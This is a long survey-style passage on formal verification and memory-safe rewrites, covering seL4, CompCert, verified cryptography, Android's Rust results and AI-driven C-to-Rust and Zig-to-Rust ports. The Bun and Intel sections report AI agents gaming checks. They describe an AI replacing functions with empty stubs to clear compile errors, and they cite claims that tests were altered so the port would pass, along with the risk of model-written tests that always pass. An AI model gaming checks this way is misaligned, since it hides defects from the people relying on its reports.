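The security of cryptographic software also depends on unproved mathematical assumptions. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can factor this product can forge the owner's signature, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A theorem about the security of a signature scheme therefore usually has the form "if a certain mathematical problem is hard, no attacker with realistic computing power can forge a signature".

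*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had reduced the cost of forging signatures with 1024-bit keys and found a cheaper way to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Correct code would not protect someone who still relies on a 1024-bit key, because these attacks exploit the mathematics rather than a mistake in the program. The remedy is a longer key or a different scheme. Even assuming that factoring is hard may not be enough. *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (TechSpot, 2026) covered a technique, published in September 2026, that forges signatures without factoring the key and is practical against 1024-bit keys. Security standards had already deprecated keys of that length.

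Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) distinguishes mistakes in code from flaws in algorithms. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview first found vulnerabilities in several cryptographic libraries, all caused by incorrect implementation, the kind of mistake a proof about code can rule out. It later helped researchers find mathematical weaknesses in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and in a weakened version of the AES cipher, though neither result affects systems in use.

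That may not be true of more recent findings. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed results affecting "some cryptography currently in use". *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reports that the agencies named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) attributes the warning to unpublished work at OpenAI and Anthropic. A verified program can therefore become insecure years after its developers finish the proof, even if its code never changes.

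### Claims about the physical world

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs about code do not carry over to claims about the physical world. He was mainly criticising plans by Tegmark, Omohundro, Dalrymple and others to prove that AI systems are safe. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain design errors in the computer that helped it land, but their work did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that, in one analysis, software accounted for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

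Dickson also considers the proposal to prove that a DNA sequence is unlikely to cause harm. Such a proof would require an exact model of how a new virus affects a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson accepts that models can give rough estimates of such risks, but he doesn't expect strong guarantees soon.

His argument matters less for a compression library than for pacemakers and power plants, which Atlas Computing included among its targets. Engineers could prove that a pacemaker's software sends a pulse within a set time after the sensor reports a missed beat. They would still need physical tests and clinical trials to show that the sensor will detect the missed beat and that the pulse will restart the heart.

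### What undecidability rules out

Rice's theorem can look like a more basic obstacle. It rules out any algorithm that correctly decides, for every program, whether the program has a given property of what programs compute, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

No tool can always decide whether a program sorts its input, because such a tool could also decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. To test whether a program M stops, we could use the tool to check a new program that runs M to the end, discards the result, and then sorts its own input. The new program sorts its input if and only if M stops.

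So nobody, including an AI system, can build a verifier that gives the right answer for every program. But the theorem still allows a proof that a particular program sorts, and it allows verifiers that sometimes return no answer, as real ones do. Developers of a verified replacement can also avoid code that is hard to reason about. Someone who verifies existing code has less freedom, but the engineers who wrote it usually had some reason to think it would work, and a proof can often build on that reason.

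Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, prove a related limit on translating mathematics from ordinary language into Lean: resolving every ambiguity in such texts is, in general, even harder than deciding whether programs stop. This result is also about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out people translating a particular specification correctly. The paper's examples of AI mistranslations are more worrying in practice. One is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. For software, a mismatch between two proofs wouldn't matter as long as the Lean theorem states the right property, but a mistranslated specification would mean the proof was about the wrong property.

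### Who checks the definitions

Keles argues that claims of formal verification are hard to check. Anyone can confirm a reported bug by running the program on the same input. To confirm that a program has been verified, somebody has to check the definitions, the models and the prover, though they don't need to read the proof. A mistake in any of these three can undermine the whole claim. Proofs about binaries remove some of this work, but Keles thinks they solve only a small part of the problem, because the models of the processor and of Linux still need checking.

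In the past, people could rely partly on a verified project's reputation and long scrutiny. Other researchers reviewed seL4 and CompCert for years and built on them, and still found bugs. More recently, Symbolic Software (2026) reported vulnerabilities in verified cryptographic libraries. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than experts can examine that closely. He is optimistic about the technique but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead state which properties they have proved and what they still trust.

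Leip had offered a partial answer two weeks earlier. The proofs grow with the program, but nobody has to read them. The checker and the machine model take work only once, and the statements about each program are much shorter than the proofs. If a thousand verified programs use the same processor model, it is worth having experts review it very carefully, and they can test it by running the same instructions on the model and on a real processor. But an error in the model could affect all thousand programs.

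This answer works well for checkers and machine models, but less well for specifications, because most programs need their own. A weak property such as "never crashes" can be stated almost identically for many libraries, so reviewers can reuse most of their work. Full functional correctness requires a new definition for each kind of program, and someone who understands the program's purpose has to check it. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck is moving to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. Keles expects writing specifications to be hardest for software that people use directly. Nobody has a formula for a good user interface, whereas engineers can define quite precisely what a database should do.

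## Software verified by hand: cost, benefit and the bugs that remained

Before AI took over much of the work, experts had finished only a few large verification projects. Those projects are the best evidence of what verified software costs and how reliable it remains after years of use.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so an attacker who takes it over controls the whole machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it isolates programs from each other and decides which ones may communicate, but leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. As a result, it has only roughly 10,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

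Researchers in Sydney finished the first seL4 proof in 2009, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. It shows that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes. The program had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof about 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. Klein and colleagues reported about 20 person-years of work when they announced the result, which is roughly half a working day per line of C. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives 11 person-years for the same proof because he leaves out the reusable tools and libraries the group built. The lower figure is a better guide to the effort a second project would take.

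People had already tested the kernel and built things on it, but proving the C code correct exposed another 144 bugs. The group then proved that the specification enforces integrity and confidentiality, so one program can't change or read another's data without permission. A separate tool proves that the binary produced by GCC, an ordinary compiler, behaves as the C proof assumes.

Much of this work has to be repeated for each processor family. The 2009 proof covered a 32-bit Arm processor. In 2026 the company Proofcraft finished the confidentiality proof for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design found in most phones. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* explains that this was the last proof remaining, after those for correctness and integrity. The proofs still cover only a kernel running on a single processor core. Heiser expects the proof of a newer version of the kernel, for real-time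 systems, in 2027.

The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in its electric cars since 2024, and Heiser also lists a voice system for aircraft and some national-security systems among its uses. He says seL4 took no more effort than conventional high-assurance software, which comes with no proof. Heiser helped create seL4, so he is not a neutral judge, but he is comparing it with very expensive software rather than ordinary programs.

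### The CompCert compiler

CompCert, which Xavier Leroy began at the French research institute Inria, compiles C into assembly code. It comes with a proof that if the C program has a defined meaning, the assembly code does only what that meaning allows. In 2009 Leroy reported that it had taken about 42,000 lines of Rocq and three person-years of work. The compiled programs ran about 12% slower than those compiled by GCC at a common optimisation setting. AbsInt sells CompCert, and the engine maker MTU has used it to compile the control software for emergency generators in nuclear plants.

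Fisher, in *Using Formal Methods to Eliminate Exploitable Bugs*, describes the assembly code CompCert produces as "provably equivalent" to the source, which is a little too strong. The C standard doesn't define the behavior of a program that writes past the end of a buffer, so CompCert's theorem doesn't cover such a program. A verified compiler doesn't introduce bugs of its own, but bugs in the source code remain.

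### Verified cryptography and parsers

Project Everest began at Microsoft Research in 2016 and aimed to replace the software behind HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections. *Project Everest*, a long account published by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues in June 2026, gives no total for the labour, but 21 people at Microsoft alone signed up at the start for a five-year project, with varying levels of involvement. A full build now checks about 1.3 million lines of F*.

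The project's cryptographic library, HACL*, has 245,000 lines of source, from which the tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. That is less than two lines of source per line of output, compared with 23 lines of proof per line of code for seL4. The ratio is lower partly because a logic solver fills in most of the proof steps, and partly because the team often wrote one general version of an algorithm and let the tools generate many variants from it. This reuse means the ratio understates the work behind each original piece of code.

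Firefox now uses around 17 algorithms from HACL*. After a vulnerability in its old SHA-3 code, Python adopted a large part of the library, starting with the hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints. Python needed the library to handle running out of memory properly, but HACL* had not fully modelled this, so the developers revised both the code and the proofs.

The Everest team also found that nobody would consider verified code that was slow. Curve25519 is an algorithm that lets two computers agree on a secret key. WireGuard and Mozilla had wanted a faster version that used new Intel instructions, but lost interest when testers found several bugs in it. The team wrote its own version with the same instructions and proved it correct, and at publication it was the fastest known. The proof let people use an optimisation they had considered too risky.

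Amazon's s2n-bignum is a library of hand-written x86 and Arm assembly routines for the large-integer arithmetic that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography depend on. Each routine has a proof in the proof assistant HOL Light that its machine code computes the right result. Amazon uses the routines in AWS-LC, its main cryptographic library, and reported that they made RSA signatures 33% to 94% faster on its Graviton2 processors, depending on the key length. Its write-ups do not give the effort in person-years.

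Everest's parsers may be its best result in practice. A parser turns bytes from outside a program into data the program can use, and attackers often choose those bytes. Everest's tool EverParse generates a verified parser in C from a description of a message format. Since 2021, Microsoft's Azure cloud has used such parsers on the headers of every message that enters or leaves its virtual networks. Engineers wrote about 5,000 lines of format descriptions, from which EverParse generated about 30,000 lines of C. Ahman and colleagues report that the code has run for five years without incident and that nobody has patched it directly.

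Many of these formats had no specification other than the behavior of the old code. The team read that code and tested the old and new parsers against each other, for more than a hundred kinds of message. Microsoft's engineers also asked for a guarantee that a parser never reads the same part of a message twice, because an attacker could change it between reads. The original proofs did not cover this property.

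Everest did not reach its original goal because it never finished proving its code for the TLS handshake, in which two computers set up a secure connection. The team had a detailed proof on paper, but the pandemic made collaboration harder and people moved on to other work. Microsoft used the unproved handshake code for a while in its software for QUIC, a newer protocol, and then went back to its standard TLS library. A later project, Bert13, combined several tools to verify an implementation of TLS 1.3.

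### What the HACMS attackers could not do

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether software built with these methods could withstand attack. It began in 2012 and, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, ended with a final demonstration in April 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is its managers' account.

The programme used two main aircraft. According to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, researchers first tried their tools on an open-source quadcopter they could all work on. Engineers then applied the tools to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter whose software only Boeing could see. A "Red Team" of professional penetration testers assessed both vehicles at the start to provide a baseline.

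The ordinary quadcopter used as the baseline had poor security. In a video that Air & Space Forces Magazine describes, the attackers entered it through an unpatched flaw in its camera, overwrote the encryption keys that protected its radio link, and flew it back to their own base. They could not do this to the rebuilt version.

According to an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, the Red Team had six weeks to attack the helicopter and more access to its onboard network than a real attacker could expect. Klein and colleagues' *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) explains that the attackers started with full control of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that ran Linux and the camera software on the mission computer. seL4 was supposed to confine them to that virtual machine, and they failed to break out or disrupt the flight.

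Starting the attackers inside makes this a much harder test than making them find a way in first. But Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, which led one of the teams, overstated the result when he told reporters that the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker" (*Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, Aviation Today, 2017). The team's proofs did not cover everything on the helicopter. Six weeks without a break-in is also a kind of test and, as Dijkstra warned, testing can show that bugs exist but not that none remain.

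The exercise also doesn't show how much the proofs contributed, because the engineers had also divided the software into isolated parts and rewritten some of it in safer languages. A third helicopter with the same design but an unverified kernel might have survived six weeks too, but the exercise didn't include one. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021, DARPA invited people to steal a drone running seL4. Heiser reports that nobody managed it, but this test had no comparison either.

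### Searching verified software for bugs

Some researchers have searched for mistakes in verified systems. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs with a defined meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used compilers.

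Yang and colleagues found six cases in which CompCert produced wrong code because of errors in its front end, which reads the C source and had no proof at the time. Two more bugs involved a PowerPC instruction that has room for only a 16-bit number. CompCert's model of the processor did not include this limit, so the compiler could emit a number that didn't fit, and the assembler rejected it. The researchers found no errors in the middle of the compiler, where the optimisations are, although every other compiler they tested had some there. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which they could not find wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time spent testing it. Leroy responded by extending the proof to some of the front end.

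Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy's *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. The researchers spent more than eight months reviewing code and testing, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and other programs. The other five were in specifications and verification tools. Among the serious bugs, a large packet could crash a Verdi server, and a crash of the prover could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program. The researchers looked specifically for errors in the proved protocols and found none.

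The reports about libcrux are more recent and more bitter. libcrux is a partly verified Rust library, and Firefox uses some of its code. It comes from Cryspen, whose chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, also worked on HACL*. In December 2025, GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) listed a flaw in an unverified fallback routine that made some Arm machines compute wrong keys and invalid signatures. The security firm Symbolic Software then published a series of critical posts, beginning with *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) on 5 February.

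Several of the flaws were in code that the proofs did not cover. The related library hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library would then reuse a number that must never repeat under the same key. With one common cipher, this reuse lets an attacker forge messages.

Bhargavan (2026) replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He acknowledged two bugs, both in unverified code, and wrote that so far "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He compared this with HACL*, where in nine years the developers had twice found mistakes in the specifications, and users had more often found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the generated code.

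Symbolic Software answered the same day with three mistakes in libcrux's specifications and proofs, in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) (CE Labs is its other name for Cryspen). One concerned ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers. Part of ML-KEM expands a compressed number x of d bits:

```
specification in libcrux:   (3329·x + 1664) / 2^d
published standard:         (3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

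(both rounded down to a whole number)
```

For d = 1 and x = 0, the standard gives 0 and the libcrux specification gives 832. The two disagree often enough that no correct program could meet the specification. Symbolic Software slightly overstates the problem when it claims that they disagree on every input for each d that ML-KEM uses, since both give 0 when d = 11 and x = 0.

The Rust code that people run used the right formula. An attempt to prove it against this specification would have failed and exposed the specification's mistake, but the build settings made F* accept the relevant module without checking it. In another module, a lemma wrongly stated that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, fit in a single bit. The build classed that module as slow to verify and skipped its proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated check that turned them on. Cryspen's status file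 listed both modules as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change must "reverify all the code", which is hard to reconcile with these settings.

*Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reported a bug in the library's code for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. A verifier must reject a signature if any number in one part of it is too large. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit is 130,994 and the format allows nothing above 131,072. libcrux mistakenly used a limit of 262,066, so the check could never reject anything. A dishonest signer could therefore produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other programs rejected. The proofs did not cover this code, which Cryspen fixed on 4 March. The post also reported a specification that defined the product of x and y as x times x. This error did not affect the running code, but a proof that relied on the false definition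 would have been worthless.

In March, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) extended the criticism to Cryspen's TLS software. By June, Nadim Kobeissi, who runs Symbolic Software, had counted thirteen flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs (*Verification Theatre*, 2026). He also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but says the two projects differ considerably in how well they document what they have proved and whether they run the proofs automatically.

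Symbolic Software sells security reviews and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026, but its reports give file names and line numbers, so anyone can check the errors. Its claims about the consequences need more caution. For example, it suggests that one ML-DSA flaw might help attackers forge signatures, but doesn't demonstrate a forgery. Cryspen's advisory for its February fixes, *GHSA 435G FCV3 8J26* (2026), rated the bugs low in severity.

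### Faults at the edges

None of these searches found a fault in running code that had a completed proof against a correct specification.

| Where people looked | Faults in unproved code | Faults in specifications, models or tools |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert (Yang and colleagues) | 6 | 2 |
| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 11 | 5 |
| HACL*, 2017–2026 (Bhargavan) | more than 2 | 2 |
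| libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi) | 9 | 4 |

For HACL*, this is probably not only because most of the code was unproved. HACL* has 135,000 lines of generated code and only 1,800 lines of unverified C, so if bugs were spread evenly, nearly 99% would be in the generated code. CompCert is also good evidence because random tests exercised its proved and unproved parts together, and because testing other compilers gives a baseline for how many bugs such tests find in ordinary optimisers.

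Verification tools also had bugs. Ahman and colleagues count 26 in F* that could have let it accept a false proof, three of them still open. They found another six in the code that turns verified programs into C. One involved the expression (255 + 1) / 2 on 8-bit numbers. In the verified program, 255 + 1 wraps round to 0, so the result is 0. C first converts the numbers to a wider type and gets 128. The developers found all six bugs through failing tests, so the generated C still needed testing even after the source had been proved.

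These cases can't show how often verified software fails in general. The projects chose small programs with clear specifications, usually in cryptography, compilers or kernels, and the very good engineers who wrote them might have written few bugs anyway. Ahman and colleagues, after verifying some of OpenSSL's most intricate assembly code, were amazed that such code is nearly always correct without any proof. The builders also reported much of the favorable evidence, including the five years without incident at Azure and the history of HACL*.

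The searches also had limits. Csmith tests only the features of C that it can generate. The libcrux flaws came from a critic looking for embarrassing cases, so they are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are. But counting bugs in finished software leaves out a large benefit of verification. The 144 faults that the seL4 proof exposed aren't in these counts because the developers had already fixed them.

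### Why use stayed narrow

The first proof is only part of the work, because later changes to the program must be verified too. Klein and colleagues described a new seL4 feature that altered less than 5% of the kernel's code but took about a person-year to verify, because it affected assumptions throughout the proof. Since 2009 the kernel's proofs have grown from 200,000 lines to well over a million.

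The tools change as well. F* developed so quickly that the HACL* team stayed on an old version in 2017 and 2018, then needed nearly a year to catch up. The team also kept a 2019 version of Z3, its logic solver, until 2024. One reason was that a harmless edit, even renaming a variable, can make the solver search differently and fail to find a proof it found the day before. With 600,000 automatic proofs, a failure rate of 0.001% would break six at a time. The team worked hard to avoid this, including by rewriting one troublesome piece of code with most of the reasoning spelled out by hand. But solvers also saved labour elsewhere, because they usually repaired the proof without help after a small change to the program.

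Large programs were mostly too much work to verify by hand. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If so, a system with a specification a thousand times the size of seL4's would take a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years. Splitting the system into a thousand equal modules could theoretically reduce this to 11,000 person-years, but Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic because the modules' specifications would add up to more than the original.

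Very few people could do the work. The TLS proof required knowledge of the protocol, low-level programming, cryptographic proofs and F*, and nobody on the Everest team was expert in all of them. Using a verified component can be difficult too. seL4 comes without a file system or device drivers, and designing a good system on top of it takes rare skills. According to Heiser, most of the successful products came from companies that worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of his university.

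## Field evidence on rewriting in memory-safe languages

Many more companies have tried memory-safe languages than have tried verification, and Google has published several years of results from Android.

### Rust's rules

In Rust, every value has exactly one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value's memory, so programmers can't forget to free it or free it twice. Assigning a list to another variable moves the ownership:

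```
let a = vec![1, 2, 3];    // a owns the list
let b = a;                // now b owns it
println!("{}", a[0]);     // error: a no longer has a value
```

Code can also borrow a value, which means using it through a reference without owning it. At any moment a value can have many references that only read it, or a single reference that can change it, but not both. No reference may outlive the value.

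```
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];        // a read-only reference into the list
v.push(4);                // error: push has to change v
println!("{}", first);
```

A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program. If the list has no room for a fourth element, `push` copies the list to a larger block of memory and frees the old one, and `first` then points to freed memory. Reading that memory is a use-after-free, a kind of bug that attackers often exploit. Rust's compiler rejects the program whether or not the list would have moved.

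The same rules stop two threads from changing the same data at once without a lock. They don't cover array indexes, which the program still checks as it runs.

Some code can't follow these rules. A program that calls a C library or controls hardware has to use pointers that the compiler can't track, and Rust allows this inside blocks marked "unsafe". amcrypto.jp lists the five extra operations such a block permits: following a raw pointer, calling a function marked unsafe (which includes C functions), using a global variable that can change, reading a union (memory that can hold one of several types), and implementing an interface marked unsafe. The compiler still checks ordinary references inside the block, but the programmer has to make sure that safe code elsewhere can't corrupt memory through it. A single mistake can break the guarantee for the whole program. The share of unsafe code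 therefore measures how much code people have to check by hand, not how much risk remains.

### What the 70% figure counts

The estimate that memory errors cause about 70% of vulnerabilities comes from large companies that counted bugs in their own products. Microsoft reported this figure in 2019 for the vulnerabilities it fixed each year, and Chrome's developers later found about the same share among their serious security bugs. Google gave the same figure for Android's high-severity vulnerabilities when it approved Rust for the system's low-level code, according to TechRadar's *Google turns to Rust to remedy Android vulnerabilities*.

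The figure covers vulnerabilities, often only the serious ones, found in products with a lot of C and C++, so it doesn't apply to software in general. A website written in Python, for example, will have few memory errors of its own but plenty of other flaws. The figure also doesn't measure the share of attacks that exploit memory errors, which may be higher. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*, memory errors are "an overwhelming majority" of the zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that Google's Project Zero team has tracked in real attacks.

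### Android since 2019

According to ThreatDown, Google's count covers critical and high-severity vulnerabilities in the Android security bulletin, including those its own staff found. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and from 76% of the total to 35% (21CTO, *How Rust is Making Android Safer*). The Hacker News (2025) reported fewer than 50 for 2024. Google's own account, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), reports that in 2025 the memory-safety share fell below 20% for the first time.

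Memory errors' share of vulnerabilities also seems to have fallen partly because other kinds became more common. If the counts and percentages refer to the same vulnerabilities, Android had about 70 of other kinds in 2019 and about 158 in 2022, and the total fell by only a sixth. Perhaps researchers looked harder for other flaws once memory errors became scarce. Risk probably fell by more than a sixth, since memory errors tend to be more severe and easier to reach remotely.

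Rust can't be the only cause of the decline. Most of it came before the end of 2022, and until then Google's developers were still adding far more C++ than Rust to Android. Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, may have contributed, and so may better testing and defences. Before-and-after figures from one company aren't enough to separate these causes.

Comparing Rust and C++ code within Android is more informative. By November 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, a buffer overflow in the image decoder CrabbyAVIF that it fixed before any public release. That is 0.2 per million lines, against a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. One bug is a tiny sample, but even six would leave the density more than 800 times lower than in C and C++. A bigger problem is that people have had far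 longer to find bugs in the C and C++ code, though that seems unlikely to explain more than a small part of the difference.

Vander Stoep also compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers. Google's engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. This is evidence against the idea that Rust's safety slows development, though the comparison was not a controlled experiment because teams chose which language to use for each job.

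Very little of this evidence is about rewriting. Google concentrated on using Rust for new code and left most of the old C++ in place. It has replaced some components, such as Chromium's parsers for PNG images, JSON and web fonts, but Android's figures mainly support writing new code in Rust and don't show what happens when someone translates a large existing program.

### Intel's translator

IDEAS, a C-to-Rust translator that Intel built for DARPA's TRACTOR programme, tightly constrains its language model. According to *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), ordinary software splits the C program into functions, data structures and global variables, then sends them to the model piece by piece, starting with those that the others depend on. Each request includes relevant Rust code from earlier steps and examples of how the C program uses the piece. A compiler setting forbids unsafe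 code, and the tool retries a piece that doesn't compile, up to a set limit.

To test equivalence, IDEAS wraps each translated piece so that the remaining C code can call it, substitutes it for the original, and runs the tests on the combined program. If a test fails, the model translates the piece again. The wrappers contain unsafe code, but the last step removes them. For data structures, another test converts a C structure to Rust and back and checks that nothing was lost. The model writes the converters and these tests together, so Arvinte and Cornelius warn that it could produce tests that always pass.

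IDEAS was tried on TRACTOR's second set of test projects, 80 C programs of 150 to 3,000 lines each that use features likely to cause memory errors. The table shows how many projects passed all their tests.

| Model | Without test feedback | With test feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 |

Newer models would probably do better. But some of the projects have only one test, and the tests cover only behaviour that the C standard defines.

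Many real libraries have patchy tests, so the Intel team also had Claude Mythos Preview write equivalence tests for 68 libraries from the same set. For the median library, the tests covered 91% of branches and cost $4.20. They worked as well as the experts' tests when IDEAS used them as feedback, though passing them doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent.

The largest trial used a command-line program based on libgit2, a library for working with Git repositories. Arvinte and Cornelius left out its tests to see how hard it would be to repair a translation that had only been made to compile. IDEAS turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe code. This cost about $2,500, or 2 cents a line, at 55 cents for each of roughly 4,600 pieces.

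The result compiled, but `git blame`, the command that shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. The translation compared the addresses of two objects instead of their contents. Both comparisons are memory-safe, so the compiler did not flag the error. The model had also left some file-handling functions as empty stubs. After eight hours of human work and $6.50 of further AI use, the benchmark script ran without crashing and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on one repository. The repair was cheap, but these checks provide little evidence about whether the commands nobody checked work correctly.

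### The Bun rewrite

The largest case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser and gets over 22 million downloads a month. It was written in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port it to Rust. He works for Anthropic, which makes the model and owns Bun. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the port covered 535,496 lines of Zig and took 11 days. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. He thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year.

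Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, at least two others looked for mistakes in it, and another applied the corrections. The first attempt to compile the result produced about 16,000 errors. Claude began removing them by replacing functions with empty stubs, much as in Intel's trial, until Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

Bun was a good candidate for porting because its tests are written in TypeScript and work regardless of the language Bun is written in. On Linux, the finished port passed 60,624 tests containing 1.39 million checks. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted tests to achieve this. Heise online's *AI Porting* reports critics' objection that some old tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both claims may be true, since tests can be changed without being skipped or deleted.

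About 4% of Bun's Rust is inside unsafe blocks, the same share as in Android, though the quality of that code may differ. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes a bug report, made before the port was released, that showed safe code reading memory the program had already freed. An unsafe block had created a reference without tying it to the owner of the memory, so the compiler could not check that the owner still existed when the reference was used. Rust's *Miri*, a tool that runs programs and checks for such errors, caught the bug. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which is itself AI-generated, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that safe code could replace about 9,300. The other 4,000 or so would have to stay, many because Bun depends on C and C++ libraries.

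Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, Bun's Zig code did necessary work inside an assertion (a check that something is true), which Zig runs in every build. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler drops from release builds, so the work still happened for developers testing a debug build but not for users.

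In another case, the port reproduced an off-by-one error from the Zig code that could write past the end of an array. Zig's bounds checks had been off in the Mac and Linux builds, but Rust's were on, so the program halted instead of overwriting memory.

Bun's first stable Rust release came on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (2026) announced over 2,900 fixes since version 1.3, along with many new features. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed another 202 issues and labelled 15 of them as regressions from 1.4.0, such as network requests that timed out too early. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) added 166 more fixes in October. The release notes don't trace the 15 regressions to the port, and the new features may have caused some of them. Until 1.4.1, closing the program's input at the wrong moment on Windows could still corrupt memory.

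Sumner also counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version of Bun that the Rust version fixes. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, the Rust version used 609 MB of memory, down from 6,745 MB. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, adopted the Rust version before its official release because it did better in tests than the Zig version, which had leaked memory under load.

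It is hard to say how much of this is due to Rust. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the main problem was the quality of Bun's code. He has an obvious interest in defending his language, but Sumner also says that other Zig users don't have the bugs Bun had. A bad program usually gets better when somebody goes through every file, whatever language they use. The rewrite also caused delays. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* complained of three months without a stable release, the longest gap since 2022, and more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes waiting for a decision).

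Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* strongly favours Rust but opposes both wholesale rewrites and automatic translation. It argues partly that AI rarely succeeds at tasks that would take a person more than four hours, a claim the Bun port shows is out of date. Its other objection, that translation is the easy part and making the result sound takes long work afterwards, holds up better. It recommends that developers draw clear boundaries inside the old program, write tests for each part, and replace one part at a time. Sumner considered this and decided against it because an incremental port needs a lot of temporary code to join the two languages.

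The Great Refactor budgeted about 5 cents a line for AI. Intel's libgit2 trial cost less than that, but most of the resulting program hadn't been checked. Bun's port, which went through repeated rounds of review and testing, cost six times as much.

### Flaws that Rust does not prevent

The program sudo lets permitted users run commands as the administrator. Ubuntu 25.10 made sudo-rs, a rewrite in Rust, its default version in October 2025, and in November the sudo-rs developers fixed two security flaws. The first was that if a user typed a password but didn't press Enter before the prompt timed out, the typed characters appeared on the screen. The second affected systems set to ask for the target account's password instead of the user's own. On those systems, sudo-rs recorded the wrong account as authenticated, so someone who knew one account's password might be able to act as another without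 entering that account's password.

Neither flaw involves memory, and even a perfect type checker would have accepted both. The original sudo also had a serious flaw, a buffer overflow that had let any local user become administrator for nearly ten years before researchers found it in 2021. Safe Rust would have prevented that overflow.

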